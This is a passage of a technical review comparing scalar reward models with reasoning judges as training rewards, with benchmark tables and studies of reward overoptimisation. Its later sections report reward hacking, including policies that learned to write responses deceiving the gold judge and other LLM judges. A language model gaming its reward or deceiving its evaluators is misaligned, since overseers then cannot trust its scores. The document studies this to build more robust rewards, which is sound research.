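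| RM-Bench, code | 65.0 | 65.5 | 66.4 | 66.8 |
| RM-Bench, hard part | 61.6 | 66.7 | 75.9 | 81.3 |
| PPE Correctness, overall | 65.8 | 67.2 | 64.0 | 72.1 |
| PPE, mathematics | 76.1 | 89.0 | 85.6 | 92.7 |
| PPE, code | 59.5 | 56.9 | 50.0 | 61.6 |
| PPE, instruction following | 64.1 | 53.2 | 52.3 | 55.4 |

On familiar data, the scalar scorer beat the trained judge in every subject, even mathematics (0.606 to 0.541). On RM-Bench, the judge led by 5.6 points. Almost nine tenths of that lead came from mathematics, while the scorer was close behind in code and slightly ahead in safety. The two were level on the easy part of RM-Bench. The scorer fell behind when the wrong response had the more elaborate style, which suggests it had learned some shortcuts despite the filtering.

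The untrained judge, which is the base model with a judging prompt, was far worse than the scalar scorer on familiar data but better on both unfamiliar benchmarks. Much of what the scorer gained from its 43,201 examples was evidently specific to their sources.

In an apparent exception, the scalar scorer beat the trained judge on PPE Correctness by 1.8 points on average. But reinforcement learning had lowered the judge's score there by 3.2 points, so the judge had also got worse outside its training data. By subject, the trained judge led by 9.5 points in mathematics but trailed by 9.5 in code and 11.8 in instruction following.

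Some of the judge's errors come from how it reports scores. It prints them to one decimal place, so responses can tie, and Lee and colleagues found that a scalar head reading the same text ranked responses much better than the printed scores did. This can't explain the results on instruction following, where LatentRM has a scalar head and still scored 8.7 points below the plain scorer. The input format may explain them, because the plain scorer rated each response separately, while the judge and LatentRM read all the candidates for a prompt at once. It is easy to make mistakes when checking a word limit or a banned letter across a long list.

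All of these results come from a single training run. Another run with a different random seed could easily reverse a gap of a point or two, though probably not the 20-point gap in mathematics. Shan and colleagues saw a similar pattern in critics, where writing out the reasoning helped more on unfamiliar problems.

### Training the rationale to help the head

LatentRM did better than both of its rivals on familiar and unfamiliar data. Its generator reads a prompt $x$ and several responses, then writes a rationale $z$ with criteria, an evaluation of each response and a printed score. The scalar head reads all of this and produces its own score $s$ for each response. The Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to longer lists, turns these scores into the probability of the correct ranking $y$:

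$$p(y \mid x, z) = \prod_{i=1}^{k} \frac{e^{s_{y_i}}}{\sum_{j=i}^{k} e^{s_{y_j}}}$$

Here $y_i$ is the response in position $i$ of the correct ranking. The probability of the whole ranking is the product of the probabilities of choosing the best response first, then the best of the rest, and so on. If three responses in the correct order have scores of 2, 1 and 0, the two choices have probabilities of 0.67 and 0.73, and the whole ranking has a probability of 0.49.

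Ideally, training would maximise the probability of the correct ranking averaged over every rationale the generator might write. Lee and colleagues maximise a lower bound that is easier to estimate:

$$\log \mathbb{E}_z\big[p(y \mid x, z)\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_z\big[\log p(y \mid x, z)\big]$$

Suppose one rationale leads the head to give the correct ranking a probability of 0.9, and another leads it to 0.6. The left side is −0.29 and the right side is −0.31. The right side also gives a reward for each rationale, −0.11 for the first and −0.51 for the second. Training compares each reward with the group's average and makes the first rationale more likely and the second less likely, so nobody has to define a good rationale in advance. At the same time, it trains the head to do better with both.

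This objective accounts for only a small part of the improvement. A comparison model with the same layout instead rewarded its generator for ranking responses correctly with its printed scores. It reached 81.7 on RM-Bench and 71.9 on PPE Correctness, within about a point of LatentRM. Giving a scalar head a rationale as input evidently mattered much more than how the generator was trained. LatentRM's head often ranked responses correctly when the printed scores had them in the wrong order, so it does not simply copy those scores.

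LatentRM's advantage over the scalar scorer also held in a short test of policy training. After 100 steps, a policy trained with LatentRM won 58.5% of comparisons against one trained with the scalar scorer, with a correction for length, but only 51.5% against one trained with the generative judge. LatentRM would be well suited to training a direct scorer, because its head already gives graded scores that a developer could average over several rationales. Lee and colleagues did not train a direct scorer this way.

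### Twenty-six million preference pairs

A training set of 43,201 examples is small by current standards, and a scalar scorer may need more data. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources. They trained scalar reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on a curated subset of 26 million pairs, using the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss.

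The data curation had two stages. The first covered about a million preference pairs in eight rounds. Human annotators checked a small share of the labels. They had to check facts with a search engine and test code by having it run. They could consult language models but had to make the final decision themselves. Language models labelled the rest, with similar human-checked pairs in their prompts as examples.

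After each round, Liu and colleagues tested a reward model on the human-checked pairs and looked for new pairs that resembled its mistakes. If the model gave the correct preference a probability $p$ of 0.5 or less, they retrieved eight similar pairs. Otherwise they retrieved $8(1-p)$ pairs, rounded up, which meant four pairs at a probability of 0.6 and one at 0.95. In the second stage, which needed no people, reward models from the first stage filtered tens of millions of further pairs, and language models relabelled many of the pairs where the best reward model disagreed with the existing label.

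The 8-billion-parameter version built on Qwen3 scored 93.7 on RewardBench, 82.6 on RM-Bench and 73.4 on JudgeBench. The Llama 3.1 version, with the same number of parameters and the same data, scored 96.4, 92.8 and 80.0.

The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 version scored 81.6 on RM-Bench and 74.7 on PPE Correctness, compared with LatentRM's 82.8 and 72.1. Lee and colleagues' scalar scorer got 75.7 and 65.8. Training on about 600 times as many examples therefore raised a small scalar model's scores roughly as much as a written rationale did, without requiring the model to write one after training. The comparison is loose, because the two groups used different releases of the base model and Lee and colleagues' examples often ranked more than two responses.

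In tests on an earlier version of the dataset, Liu and colleagues found that curated data kept helping, while adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve on the model they started with. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on about 290,000 curated pairs, or 1.8% of that version, beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. In a single round of curation, filtering by language models alone raised the average score by 0.1 points, while filtering by people raised it by 2.3.

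The human annotation protocol makes it hard to separate the effect of more data from the effect of more reasoning. Labels improved the reward model by 0.4 points when annotators saw only the conversation and the two responses, and by 3.2 points when they followed the full protocol, with search and code execution. A label from an annotator who has run the code reflects a multi-step check, even though the scalar model learns only which response won. In this sense, Skywork-Reward-V2 is partly distilled from slow judgement, which people provided at the start of the process.

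### Better judgement or more cases

The retrieval step was designed to cover more cases by repeatedly adding pairs similar to those the model had got wrong. Covering more cases can still improve judgement. A shortcut such as preferring the longer response persists through training only while it predicts the labels, and a large, varied and carefully checked dataset contains more pairs that contradict it.

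RM-Bench provides some evidence of this. An earlier Skywork model on the same Llama base, trained on about 80,000 pairs, scored 49.3 on the hard part, no better than guessing. The new one scored 86.5. With one exception, the new models' picks also kept improving as they chose from more candidates. Wang, Mu and colleagues found that the earlier model's picks on a coding test got worse as the number of candidates grew.

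The JudgeBench scores show the limits of the extra preference data. OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model with adjustable thinking time, is a useful comparison.

| Subject | Skywork V2 on Qwen3, 0.6B | Skywork V2 on Qwen3, 8B | Skywork V2 on Llama, 8B | o3-mini, low effort | o3-mini, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 62.3 | 70.1 | 76.6 | 63.0 | 67.5 |
| Reasoning | 66.3 | 67.3 | 75.5 | 69.4 | 89.8 |
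| Mathematics | 82.1 | 82.1 | 89.3 | 83.4 | 87.5 |
| Coding | 59.5 | 73.8 | 78.6 | 83.3 | 100 |

Both 8-billion-parameter scorers beat o3-mini on knowledge, and the Llama version also beat it in mathematics. On the reasoning items, longer thinking raised o3-mini's score by 20 points, well above both scorers. The Qwen3 scorers hardly improved on these items as they grew from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. This would be expected if the items needed more dependent steps than a forward pass can easily provide, but the reasoning part of JudgeBench has only about a hundred pairs, and the Llama scorer did eight points better than its Qwen3 counterpart with the same data. Mathematics doesn't fit the explanation well either, though many of the mathematics responses show their working, which makes them easier to check in one pass.

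The highest scores deserve less weight. Moving from 3 to 8 billion parameters raised the Llama version's RM-Bench score by 11.7 points, while moving from 4 to 8 billion raised the Qwen3 version's by only one point. Both versions had the same training data, and better judgement does not obviously explain the difference. A collection of 40 million public pairs may also contain many that closely resemble items in public benchmarks. A fairer test of coverage would use prompts that people wrote after Liu and colleagues collected their data, and would check whether accuracy falls as the prompts become less like the training set.

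### Pre-training without preference labels

Preference labels are expensive, so some researchers first train a reward model on a task that needs none. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces POLAR, which learns to tell whether two responses came from the same language model. Each training example has a prompt, two responses from one model and a third from another. The scorer takes two responses at a time, and a Bradley–Terry loss trains it to score the matching pair above the mismatched pair. The examples don't label which response is better, so the scorer has to learn many kinds of difference between responses, regardless of which responses people prefer.

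A second stage trains POLAR on human preferences. Annotators rank three responses to a prompt, and POLAR learns to score the best response as more similar to the second than to the third. After training, POLAR needs a reference answer for every prompt and scores a response by its similarity to that reference. A linear head produces the score in one forward pass.

With 7 billion parameters, POLAR picked the preferred response in 81.0% of science and technology pairs, compared with 54.8% for the best existing scalar model. In creative writing, the figures were 85.5% and 57.9%. Dou and colleagues also tested the older models with the reference in the prompt and reported whichever result was better, but those models had not been trained to use a reference.

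A reference answer makes the scorer's task easier because whoever wrote it has already done the serial work. In the tank example, a scorer given a good answer containing "750 minutes" only has to detect that "750 hours" doesn't match. Writing references can be worth the effort, because a training step with 512 prompts and 4,096 responses needs only 512 of them, and the developer can reuse them in later runs. However, a scorer's accuracy with references is weak evidence of whether it could judge the same responses without them.

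Dou and colleagues removed the pre-training to see what it contributed. The remaining model was still competitive at predicting preferences but was a worse reward, so a test of preference accuracy would have missed most of the benefit of pre-training. The policy averaged 56.5 over 20 benchmarks before training. It reached 63.2 when trained with the full 7-billion-parameter POLAR, 60.8 without the pre-training, and 59.7 without both the pre-training and the reference.

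Wang, Mu and colleagues use unlabelled data to train their generative judge, GRAM-R2, to reason. They first train a separate model to justify a given preference, using 40,500 examples in which people had explained their choices. This model then writes rationales for a million labelled pairs, and the judge trains on the results. In each of three further rounds, the judge labels half a million new pairs by majority vote, the separate model justifies those labels, and the judge trains again. To filter out stock phrases, Wang, Mu and colleagues prefer justifications that are probable given the pair and improbable without it.

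They also trained two simpler models on the same million labels. One has a scalar head, and the other names the better response, apparently with no rationale, which would make it a direct scorer too. All the models in the next table started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so the table gives a rough idea of how data and reasoning trade off.

| Model | Training data | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier Skywork model, scalar head | 80,000 pairs | 64.7 |
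| Wang, Mu and colleagues, scalar head | 1 million pairs | 76.0 |
| Wang, Mu and colleagues, names the winner | 1 million pairs | 79.2 |
| GRAM-R2, writes a rationale | 1 million labelled and 1.5 million unlabelled pairs, plus human explanations | 85.7 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, scalar head | 26 million pairs | 92.8 |

GRAM-R2 scores 9.7 points higher than the scalar head and 6.5 points higher than the model that names the winner. The model that names the winner reads both responses side by side and keeps the language model's own output layer, and either change could explain why it scores better than the scalar head. *RRC* (2026) likewise reports that a generative reward model ranked responses significantly better than a scalar one with the same 3-billion-parameter base and the same preference data. GRAM-R2's remaining 6.5-point lead comes from the rationales and the extra data together. Most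 of that gain is in mathematics, code and safety, at about 8 points each, and hardly any is in chat.

When adapted to science and technology with only 1,000 preference examples, GRAM-R2 also scored 17.1 points higher than a generative reward model trained from scratch on the same examples. A developer with little data for a new subject therefore has more reason to start from a judge that reasons than a developer with millions of preference pairs.

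### A rubric fixed during training

A new criterion is a harder test than a new subject. A school might want explanations for ten-year-olds that avoid algebra, although an ordinary preference dataset would favour the algebraic solution. A developer can add this rule to a generative judge's prompt. Most scalar reward models don't accept such a rule as input, and their scores reflect the criteria they learned in training.

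*Multi-Head ProbeRM* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distils a rubric into a direct scorer. The rubric has 25 criteria in five groups: accuracy, compliance with instructions, clarity, coverage and fidelity to context. Two large language models scored 20,000 responses from 1 to 5 on each group, and the average of their scores became the target. The scorer, which is never given the rubric, is a Qwen3 model trained on 95,017 ordinary preference pairs and then frozen. Five linear probes, one for each group, read its hidden states, and the reward is the mean of their outputs.

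The 8-billion-parameter version averaged 68.1 over four benchmarks, compared with 62.5 for the scalar model from the first stage of training. A single probe trained on the teachers' average score reached 67.0, so most of the gain came from the teachers' scores and only about a point from separating the five groups. The scorer took 1,997 seconds to rate all four benchmarks, while a judge of the same size that reads a rubric and writes out its evaluation took 41,233 seconds, 20.7 times as long.

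One of the four benchmarks consists of 1,000 unpublished pairs from educational applications, labeled with teachers' preferences. Nearly every model did badly on it. The distilled scorer got 64.4, compared with 60.1 for the best large general-purpose judge and 56.5 for the earlier Skywork model. The rubric came from only 70 pairs of general conversation, so it carried over fairly well to new material. Wang, Wu and colleagues did not include Skywork-Reward-V2. Its result on this private data would have helped to settle whether its training taught it more than the kinds of cases found in public benchmarks.

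A developer could give the five groups different weights, but no weighting of accuracy, compliance, clarity, coverage and fidelity can express a new criterion such as "avoid algebra". The existing scores also overlap. When Wang, Wu and colleagues edited responses to make them less clear, the clarity score fell by 0.93 points and the compliance score by 0.86. Edits that damaged accuracy lowered the accuracy score by only 0.15 on the five-point scale, although the score fell in 88% of cases. The edits may have differed in severity, but the scorer seems much more sensitive to presentation than to facts. To adopt a new rubric, the developer would need new teacher scores and new probes, but not a new language model.

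### Scorers that read the criterion

A direct scorer can read a criterion along with the response. In the NVIDIA paper *RLBFF*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) train one on principles such as "clarity" or "accuracy of information". A language model extracted the principles from people's written feedback on responses, noted whether each response satisfied them, and quoted the supporting passage. The researchers kept only principles on which the annotators agreed, which left about 33,000 examples with 1,414 principles.

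The scorer, built on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, reads a prompt $x$, a response $y$ and a principle $c$. Its reward is the log-odds of answering "Yes":

$$r(x, y, c) = \log \pi(\text{Yes} \mid x, y, c) - \log \pi(\text{No} \mid x, y, c)$$

This takes one forward pass and less than 0.1 seconds. Wang, Zeng and colleagues trained another version that reasons before it answers, which takes more than 10 seconds. They also trained a Bradley–Terry model that is not given a principle.

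| Test | Reads a principle, no reasoning | Reads a principle and reasons | Bradley–Terry, no principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench | 83.6 | 86.2 | 78.5 |
| RM-Bench, chat | 85.3 | 80.4 | 73.6 |
| RM-Bench, mathematics | 81.9 | 92.0 | 82.7 |
| JudgeBench | 76.3 | 81.4 | 68.9 |
| JudgeBench, reasoning | 74.5 | 85.7 | 69.4 |
| PrincipleBench | 91.6 | 83.8 | 89.5 |

Stating the principle improved the direct scorer's results in chat and on JudgeBench, but not in mathematics on RM-Bench. A principle defines what to look for, but the scorer still has to determine whether the answer is right. The reasoning version outperforms the direct scorer most in mathematics, code and logical reasoning. It is built on a different model, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3, so reasoning may not account for all of the difference.

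The researchers also chose a suitable principle for each category of test. When they used "accuracy of information" throughout, the direct scorer's JudgeBench score fell from 76.3 to 70.9, only two points above the Bradley–Terry model's. Choosing the right criterion therefore raised the score more than the ability to accept one did, and a developer would need a person or a judge to make that choice.

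Wang, Zeng and colleagues built PrincipleBench, a set of 487 items, to test whether a reward model follows a stated principle. The direct scorer beat the reasoning version by almost eight points, perhaps because reasoning models learn mainly from tasks with correct answers and give too little weight to qualities such as avoiding repetition. But the Bradley–Terry model scored 89.5 without seeing any principle. A clearer or more complete response is usually better overall, so a model can do well on this benchmark even if it ignores the stated principle. The principles are also familiar, since clarity, accuracy and relevance are the most common ones in the training data.

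A stricter test would use criteria that the scorer has never seen and that sometimes favour the response people would normally reject, as "avoid algebra" does. *AdaPRA* (2026) describes RABench, which tests whether reward models can follow new principles without retraining. RABench was built for RewardAnything, a judge that reasons in writing. Running both of NVIDIA's models on such a test would show how much flexibility a judge loses without the rationale.

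Examples can replace a written criterion. Hong, Tang and Wang (2026), in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, train a scalar model that takes up to 16 preference pairs as input and estimates from them what the user values before it scores a response. Its head outputs one number for the response's quality and another for confidence. The training loss penalises confidence that the examples do not justify. In one setting, the best attainable probability for the preferred response is 0.67 after one example and 0.94 after 16.

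With more examples, this model's accuracy on RM-Bench rose from 60.5 to 70.8, still below that of an ordinary scalar model such as Lee and colleagues'. On moral dilemmas, its probabilities followed a changing mixture of preferences more closely than a generative judge's did. The method's strength is therefore flexibility rather than accuracy. It also suits preferences that are easier to demonstrate than to describe.

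A judge could write the criteria once for each prompt, and a direct scorer that reads criteria could apply them to every response. This would leave the choice of standard to the judge, which can reason about it. Five criteria would take five forward passes per response, or less than half a second at the speed NVIDIA reports, compared with more than 10 seconds for one reasoned verdict. The arrangement would not help with an answer such as "750 hours" unless one of the criteria gave the correct result.

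## What happens when a policy is trained against the score

In reinforcement learning, the policy keeps producing new responses, and each update makes the highly rated kinds more common. Training therefore works as a search for responses that the scorer overrates, so it tests the scorer harder than any fixed set of responses does. Researchers call it reward hacking when the score rises while the responses' real quality falls.

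### How training finds a scorer's errors

Suppose a training step has 256 responses. The policy gives the wrong unit in 2% of them, and the scorer overrates 60% of those, so about three responses per step get an undeserved reward. The policy also invents a source in 0.2% of its responses, and the scorer overrates 95% of those, or about one every two steps. The wrong units will probably spread first, even though a test of the scorer alone would make the invented sources look like the worse problem.

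Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, define a flaw's exposure as the expected number of undeserved rewards it produces per step. They measured exposure before training, using judges that compare mathematics answers with a reference. The flaws were very rare in their small policy's natural output, so they first fine-tuned the policy to produce them more often. In the 12 main runs where the policy exploited a flaw, the first one it exploited always had the highest exposure. That flaw was also the one the judge accepted most often in only six of those runs. The judge's overall accuracy did not help predict which flaws the policy would exploit.

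Prompt difficulty also mattered. Lyu and colleagues found exploitation only on hard prompts. They trained with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common algorithm that compares each response's reward with the rewards of other responses to the same prompt. If a judge accepts six responses out of eight, each accepted response gets a weight of 0.54 in the policy update. If it accepts only one, that response gets a weight of 2.47. A wrong answer that the judge accepts therefore has the most influence on prompts where the policy rarely succeeds. This is a disadvantage for direct scorers, which are least reliable on problems with many dependent steps.

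Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained policies directly against one-pass scores on school mathematics problems. The reward came from the probabilities a judge assigned to "Yes" and "No" when asked whether an answer was correct. The judges were general language models with no special training and were given no reference answer. The table shows how a 1.5-billion-parameter policy changed over 150 training steps, measured on 200 held-out problems.

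| Source of the reward | Answers the judge accepts | Answers that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 78% → 99% | 61% → 43% |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 65% → 93% | 61% → 44% |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 69% → 90% | 61% → 59% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 66% → 78% | 61% → 61% |
| The known correct answers | – | 61% → 65% |

Every judge accepted more answers by the end of training, but the policy did not get better at the problems. The same training improved the policy by about five points on a larger test when the reward was based on the known answers.

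The 7-billion-parameter judge accepted one answer in which the policy correctly worked out that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but gave the total as 31 instead of 41. A model can probably add three small numbers in one forward pass, so a lack of serial steps does not explain why the judge missed the error. A scorer trained on a careful judge's verdicts might have caught it.

Wang also found that judges that were better at separating correct from incorrect answers before training were fooled less deeply, with a rank correlation of −0.69 across 12 combinations of judge and policy. These judges ranged from poor to fairly good, so the correlation does not show that accuracy can predict which of two judges near the top of a benchmark will be fooled less deeply.

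### A large model in place of people

Measuring real quality throughout a training run would take a huge number of human judgements. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this by using a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of human judges. The gold model labelled pairs of responses, and they trained smaller scalar reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of its labels. They then trained a policy against one of these smaller models and used the gold model only to track how good the policy's responses really were.

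The small model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. Gao and colleagues described the gold score by a formula. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the original one, then

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ governs the early improvement and $\beta$ the later decline. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, where the gold score is $\beta d^*$. If $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.5, the score peaks at 1.36 when $d$ is 2.72 and returns to zero when $d$ is 7.39. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.4 moves the peak to $d = 4.48$ and raises the peak score to 1.79.

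Larger reward models had a lower $\beta$ and about the same $\alpha$, so they postponed the decline but did not prevent it. A penalty for moving away from the original policy had the same effect as stopping training early, and did not raise the peak.

Gao and colleagues also suspected that two reward models with the same error on test data would hold up equally well when a policy was trained against them, whatever their size and amount of training data, and they found some weak evidence for this. They tested only scalar reward models, so they didn't show whether it is also true of judges that reason. If it is, a developer could choose between a direct scorer and a reasoning judge by comparing their agreement with the gold model. They also warned that their results might not apply once policies became capable of actively manipulating a reward model.

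### Direct scorers and reasoning judges under the same gold judge

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used this design in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* to compare direct scorers with judges that reason. Their study is the most direct test so far of whether the two are equally useful as rewards. Their gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, which scored responses from 0 to 9 across a wide range of requests. They chose it partly because its reasoning is available to read and train on.

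Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3 models on about 164,000 of the gold judge's scores. The direct scorers, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, learned to give the score immediately. The reasoning judges had up to 8 billion parameters and learned in two stages. They first learned to reproduce the gold judge's reasoning as well as its score. Reinforcement learning then rewarded them according to

$$r = 1 - \frac{(\hat s - s)^2}{81}$$

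where $\hat s$ is the judge's score and $s$ the gold judge's. A judge that was three points off therefore still received 0.89. The second stage mainly taught the judges to finish their output properly, which they had failed to do 5 to 10% of the time.

Liu and colleagues measured agreement with the gold judge on 738 test responses from the same source as the training data. They used Krippendorff's alpha, scaled so that 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Fine-tuning raised the 14-billion-parameter direct scorer from 41.7 to 87.8, close to the 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge's 89.3 and above the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge's 85.9.

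Liu and colleagues then trained three policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters against these reward models for up to 1,200 steps. Both kinds of reward model supplied an expected score. During training, the gold judge scored the policies' responses to 1,000 separate prompts.

Every policy trained on a direct scorer ended up severely reward hacking. Most eventually received the scorer's maximum of 9 while their gold scores collapsed. With larger scorers, gold scores peaked higher and collapsed later, as Gao and colleagues' formula would predict. A penalty for moving away from the original policy did not prevent the collapse at any of the four strengths tested.

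The policies trained on the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges also reached nearly the maximum score from their own judges, but their gold scores rose too. Gold scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. At the smallest size, 1.7 billion parameters, gold scores fell even with a reasoning judge, though less than with the direct scorer of the same size.

The pattern was the same when the reward models compared responses in pairs. An 8-billion-parameter direct scorer agreed with the gold judge on 90.0% of pairs, and a reasoning judge agreed with it on 94.8%. Training a policy on the direct scorer led to reward hacking, while the policy trained on the reasoning judge achieved high gold scores.

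These results show that judges with equal agreement on test data can differ in robustness during training. The test responses came from the same pool as the training data, where a 14-billion-parameter model without reasoning could predict the gold judge's score almost as well as a smaller model that reasoned. As the policies changed, their responses became less like those in the pool, and only the reasoning judges continued to agree with the gold judge.

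The reasoning judges required a lot of compute. Liu and colleagues trained the policy on 32 GPUs for about 120 hours and needed another 32 to host the judge.

### What the reasoning judges needed

Liu and colleagues changed one part of the setup at a time to find out why the reasoning judges did better. The table ranks the main reward models by their agreement with the gold judge.

| Reward model | Reasoning in use | Agreement | Result of policy training |
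|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, 14B, with rubrics | None | 89.7 | Reward hacking |
| Reasoning, 8B | 982 tokens | 89.3 | High gold scores |
| Direct, 14B | None | 87.8 | Reward hacking |
| Reasoning, 8B, medium effort | 200 tokens | 86.0 | Better than low effort, worse than 982 tokens |
| Reasoning, 8B, without the gold judge's reasoning | Yes | 86.0 | Reward hacking |
| Reasoning, 4B | Yes | 85.9 | High gold scores |
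| Reasoning, 4B, without the gold judge's reasoning | Yes | 85.1 | Reward hacking |
| Reasoning, 8B, low effort | 43 tokens | 79.9 | More severe reward hacking than medium effort |

The model at the top of the table was a direct scorer that read criteria the gold judge had written for each prompt, both during its own training and during the policy's. The criteria raised its agreement with the gold judge above that of every reasoning judge, but the policies trained against it still ended in reward hacking.

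Writing a rationale was not enough either. Two of the reasoning judges were trained only by reinforcement learning on the gold judge's scores, not its reasoning. Policies trained against them failed in much the same way as those trained against direct scorers. The 8-billion-parameter judge of the two matched the medium-effort judge's agreement of 86.0, but the medium-effort judge produced better policies.

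Judges trained on shorter reasoning also did worse. Liu and colleagues had the gold judge reason at lower effort and trained new judges on the shorter text. They kept only the examples where the gold judge gave the same score as it did at high effort, so that incorrect labels would not explain the difference. The judge that wrote 43 tokens still worked much less well as a reward than the one that wrote 982.

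The experiments leave one important combination out:

| | Gives its score immediately | Reasons before its score |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the gold judge's scores | Reward hacking | Reward hacking |
| Trained on the gold judge's scores and reasoning | Not tested | High gold scores |

The gold judge's reasoning may have taught the judges which features affect the gold judge's scores, which a direct scorer could also learn. Or it may have taught them a procedure that works only when they write it out. The results with shorter reasoning seem to favour the second explanation, but short reasoning also contains less to learn from. Training a direct scorer to write the gold judge's reasoning as a second task, then having it score without writing any, could help separate these explanations. Yang and colleagues' image scorer improved with this kind of training, but they tested only its accuracy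 on benchmarks.

### What the gold scores can show

Liu and colleagues found that the policies trained against reasoning judges earned their high gold scores by learning to write responses that deceived the gold judge and also other language models acting as judges. The gold score therefore stopped measuring quality late in training, and the experiment does not show that a reasoning judge leads to a better policy than a direct scorer does.

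The reasoning judges, unlike the direct scorers, agreed with the gold judge on the responses that the policies eventually wrote. They had copied the gold judge closely enough to share its weaknesses, so a direct scorer that matched them perfectly would have led to the same deceptive policies with less compute.

This makes it hard to say how much reasoning improved the reward. Before the rapid rise, gold scores rose slowly for policies trained on reasoning judges, and some of that increase may have been real. Gold scores for policies trained on direct scorers also rose before they fell. Human ratings of responses from each stage of training would show whether the best policy trained on a reasoning judge was better than the best one trained on a direct scorer. Without them, the safest conclusion is that the direct scorers' scores diverged from the gold judge's earlier.

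### Would a better-distilled scorer hold up?

The direct scorers in this experiment could have been distilled more carefully. They learned from a single score per response, which the gold judge gave after one piece of reasoning, rather than from a distribution averaged over several rationales. Taking the expected score afterwards makes the output finer-grained, but it cannot restore information about the gold judge's uncertainty that the training labels left out.

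Averaged distributions are less noisy and would probably help somewhat. But they would still cover only the same responses as before, and the failures occurred on responses unlike those. Adding rubrics made the scorer agree more closely with the gold judge on familiar material but did not prevent the collapse. Better labels for that material might also only delay the collapse.

The best evidence in favour of a distilled scorer comes from image generation. Jin and colleagues trained an image generator for 10,000 iterations against Z-Reward, a direct scorer they had trained on a reasoning judge's score distributions. Annotators then compared the trained generator's images with the original's for 400 prompts, without knowing which were which. They preferred the trained generator's images on more prompts than the original's, by a margin of 41.3 percentage points.

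A person's preference is better evidence than another model's score, and this scorer was evidently good enough to produce a real improvement. However, Jin and colleagues did not train a second generator against an ordinary direct scorer or the reasoning teacher, so the improvement might have been just as large without any reasoning in the scorer's training. They also report only one human comparison, so we can't tell whether the images were even better earlier in training.

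On text, the short policy-training test by Lee and colleagues is less encouraging for direct scorers. The policy trained with LatentRM won 58.5% of comparisons against the policy trained with the scalar scorer, but only 56.9% against the untrained policy. This suggests that 100 steps of training with the scalar scorer left the policy slightly worse than no training. The difference is small, it comes from a single run, and a language model judged the responses.

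Judges that reason can fail just as badly. When Lai and colleagues trained a policy against RRM-32B, whose reasons were often unsound, the policy's performance collapsed, while a policy trained against Qwen3-14B, whose accuracy was nearly the same, kept improving. This result and Liu and colleagues' findings on judges that never saw the gold judge's reasoning suggest that the quality of a judge's reasoning matters more in policy training than whether it writes any.

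### Retraining the scorer as the policy changes

Liu and colleagues kept their direct scorers fixed for all 1,200 steps. A developer could instead pause policy training at intervals, collect responses from the current policy, have the reasoning judge score them, and train the direct scorer on the new scores. This would train the scorer on responses it had overrated, before such responses made up most of the policy's output.

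Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit from their formula. Suppose the developer divides the total distance $d$ into $k$ equal rounds and trains a new reward model after each one. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same and the distances add up, the final gold score is

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d + \beta \log k)$$

The gain over a single round is $\beta d \log k$. In the example with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, a single round peaks at 1.36, while four rounds covering the same distance would reach 3.24. The real benefit is likely to be smaller, because the formula has an infinite slope at zero and so overestimates the progress of very short rounds. Gao and colleagues expected it to fail with too many rounds.

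*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf and Kirk, 2025) tested this kind of retraining in AlpacaFarm, a simulated setting for learning from feedback. Reward hacking tended to decrease with each round as the reward models came closer to the true preferences, but the improvements became smaller over time. Restarting each round from the original policy was more robust, but it limited how far the policy could be optimized.

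Collecting more data before training seems to be a weaker remedy. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a limit on the improvement that a fixed set of comparisons can support. If there are $M$ comparisons and the KL divergence from the original policy is at most $K$, the limit grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\ K\}}$$

A policy that moves much further than $\log M$ gains nothing more from the data and risks reward hacking. Because this limit is logarithmic, extra data raises it slowly. In the most favourable case of the paper's model for sharing data between prompts, going from 300,000 comparisons to 26 million would raise the limit by only about 16%.

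Aouad and colleagues found the predicted growth in experiments with scalar reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and a 70-billion-parameter gold model. They selected or reweighted responses from a fixed policy rather than training one. Their limit also assumes that the developer chooses the comparisons in advance, without knowing which responses will matter. Retraining avoids this assumption because the new labels go to responses that the current policy writes.

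A direct scorer is well suited to retraining because the judge has to reason about only a small sample of responses. If the developer retrains the scorer ten times in 1,000 steps, using 20,000 new responses each time and one 750-token rationale per response, the judge would write 150 million tokens. Using the judge for every reward, with 4,096 responses per step, would take about three billion tokens, or 20 times as many. Even with eight rationales per response to obtain an averaged distribution, retraining would take less than half as many tokens as using the judge throughout.

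No study has tested this on a direct scorer distilled from a reasoning judge. Liu and colleagues' setup would suit such a test, because they have already shown how quickly a fixed scorer fails. The test would need to compare a scorer retrained on scores the judge gave after reasoning with one retrained on scores it gave without reasoning. Otherwise, it would be unclear whether any benefit came from the reasoning or from labels on newer responses.

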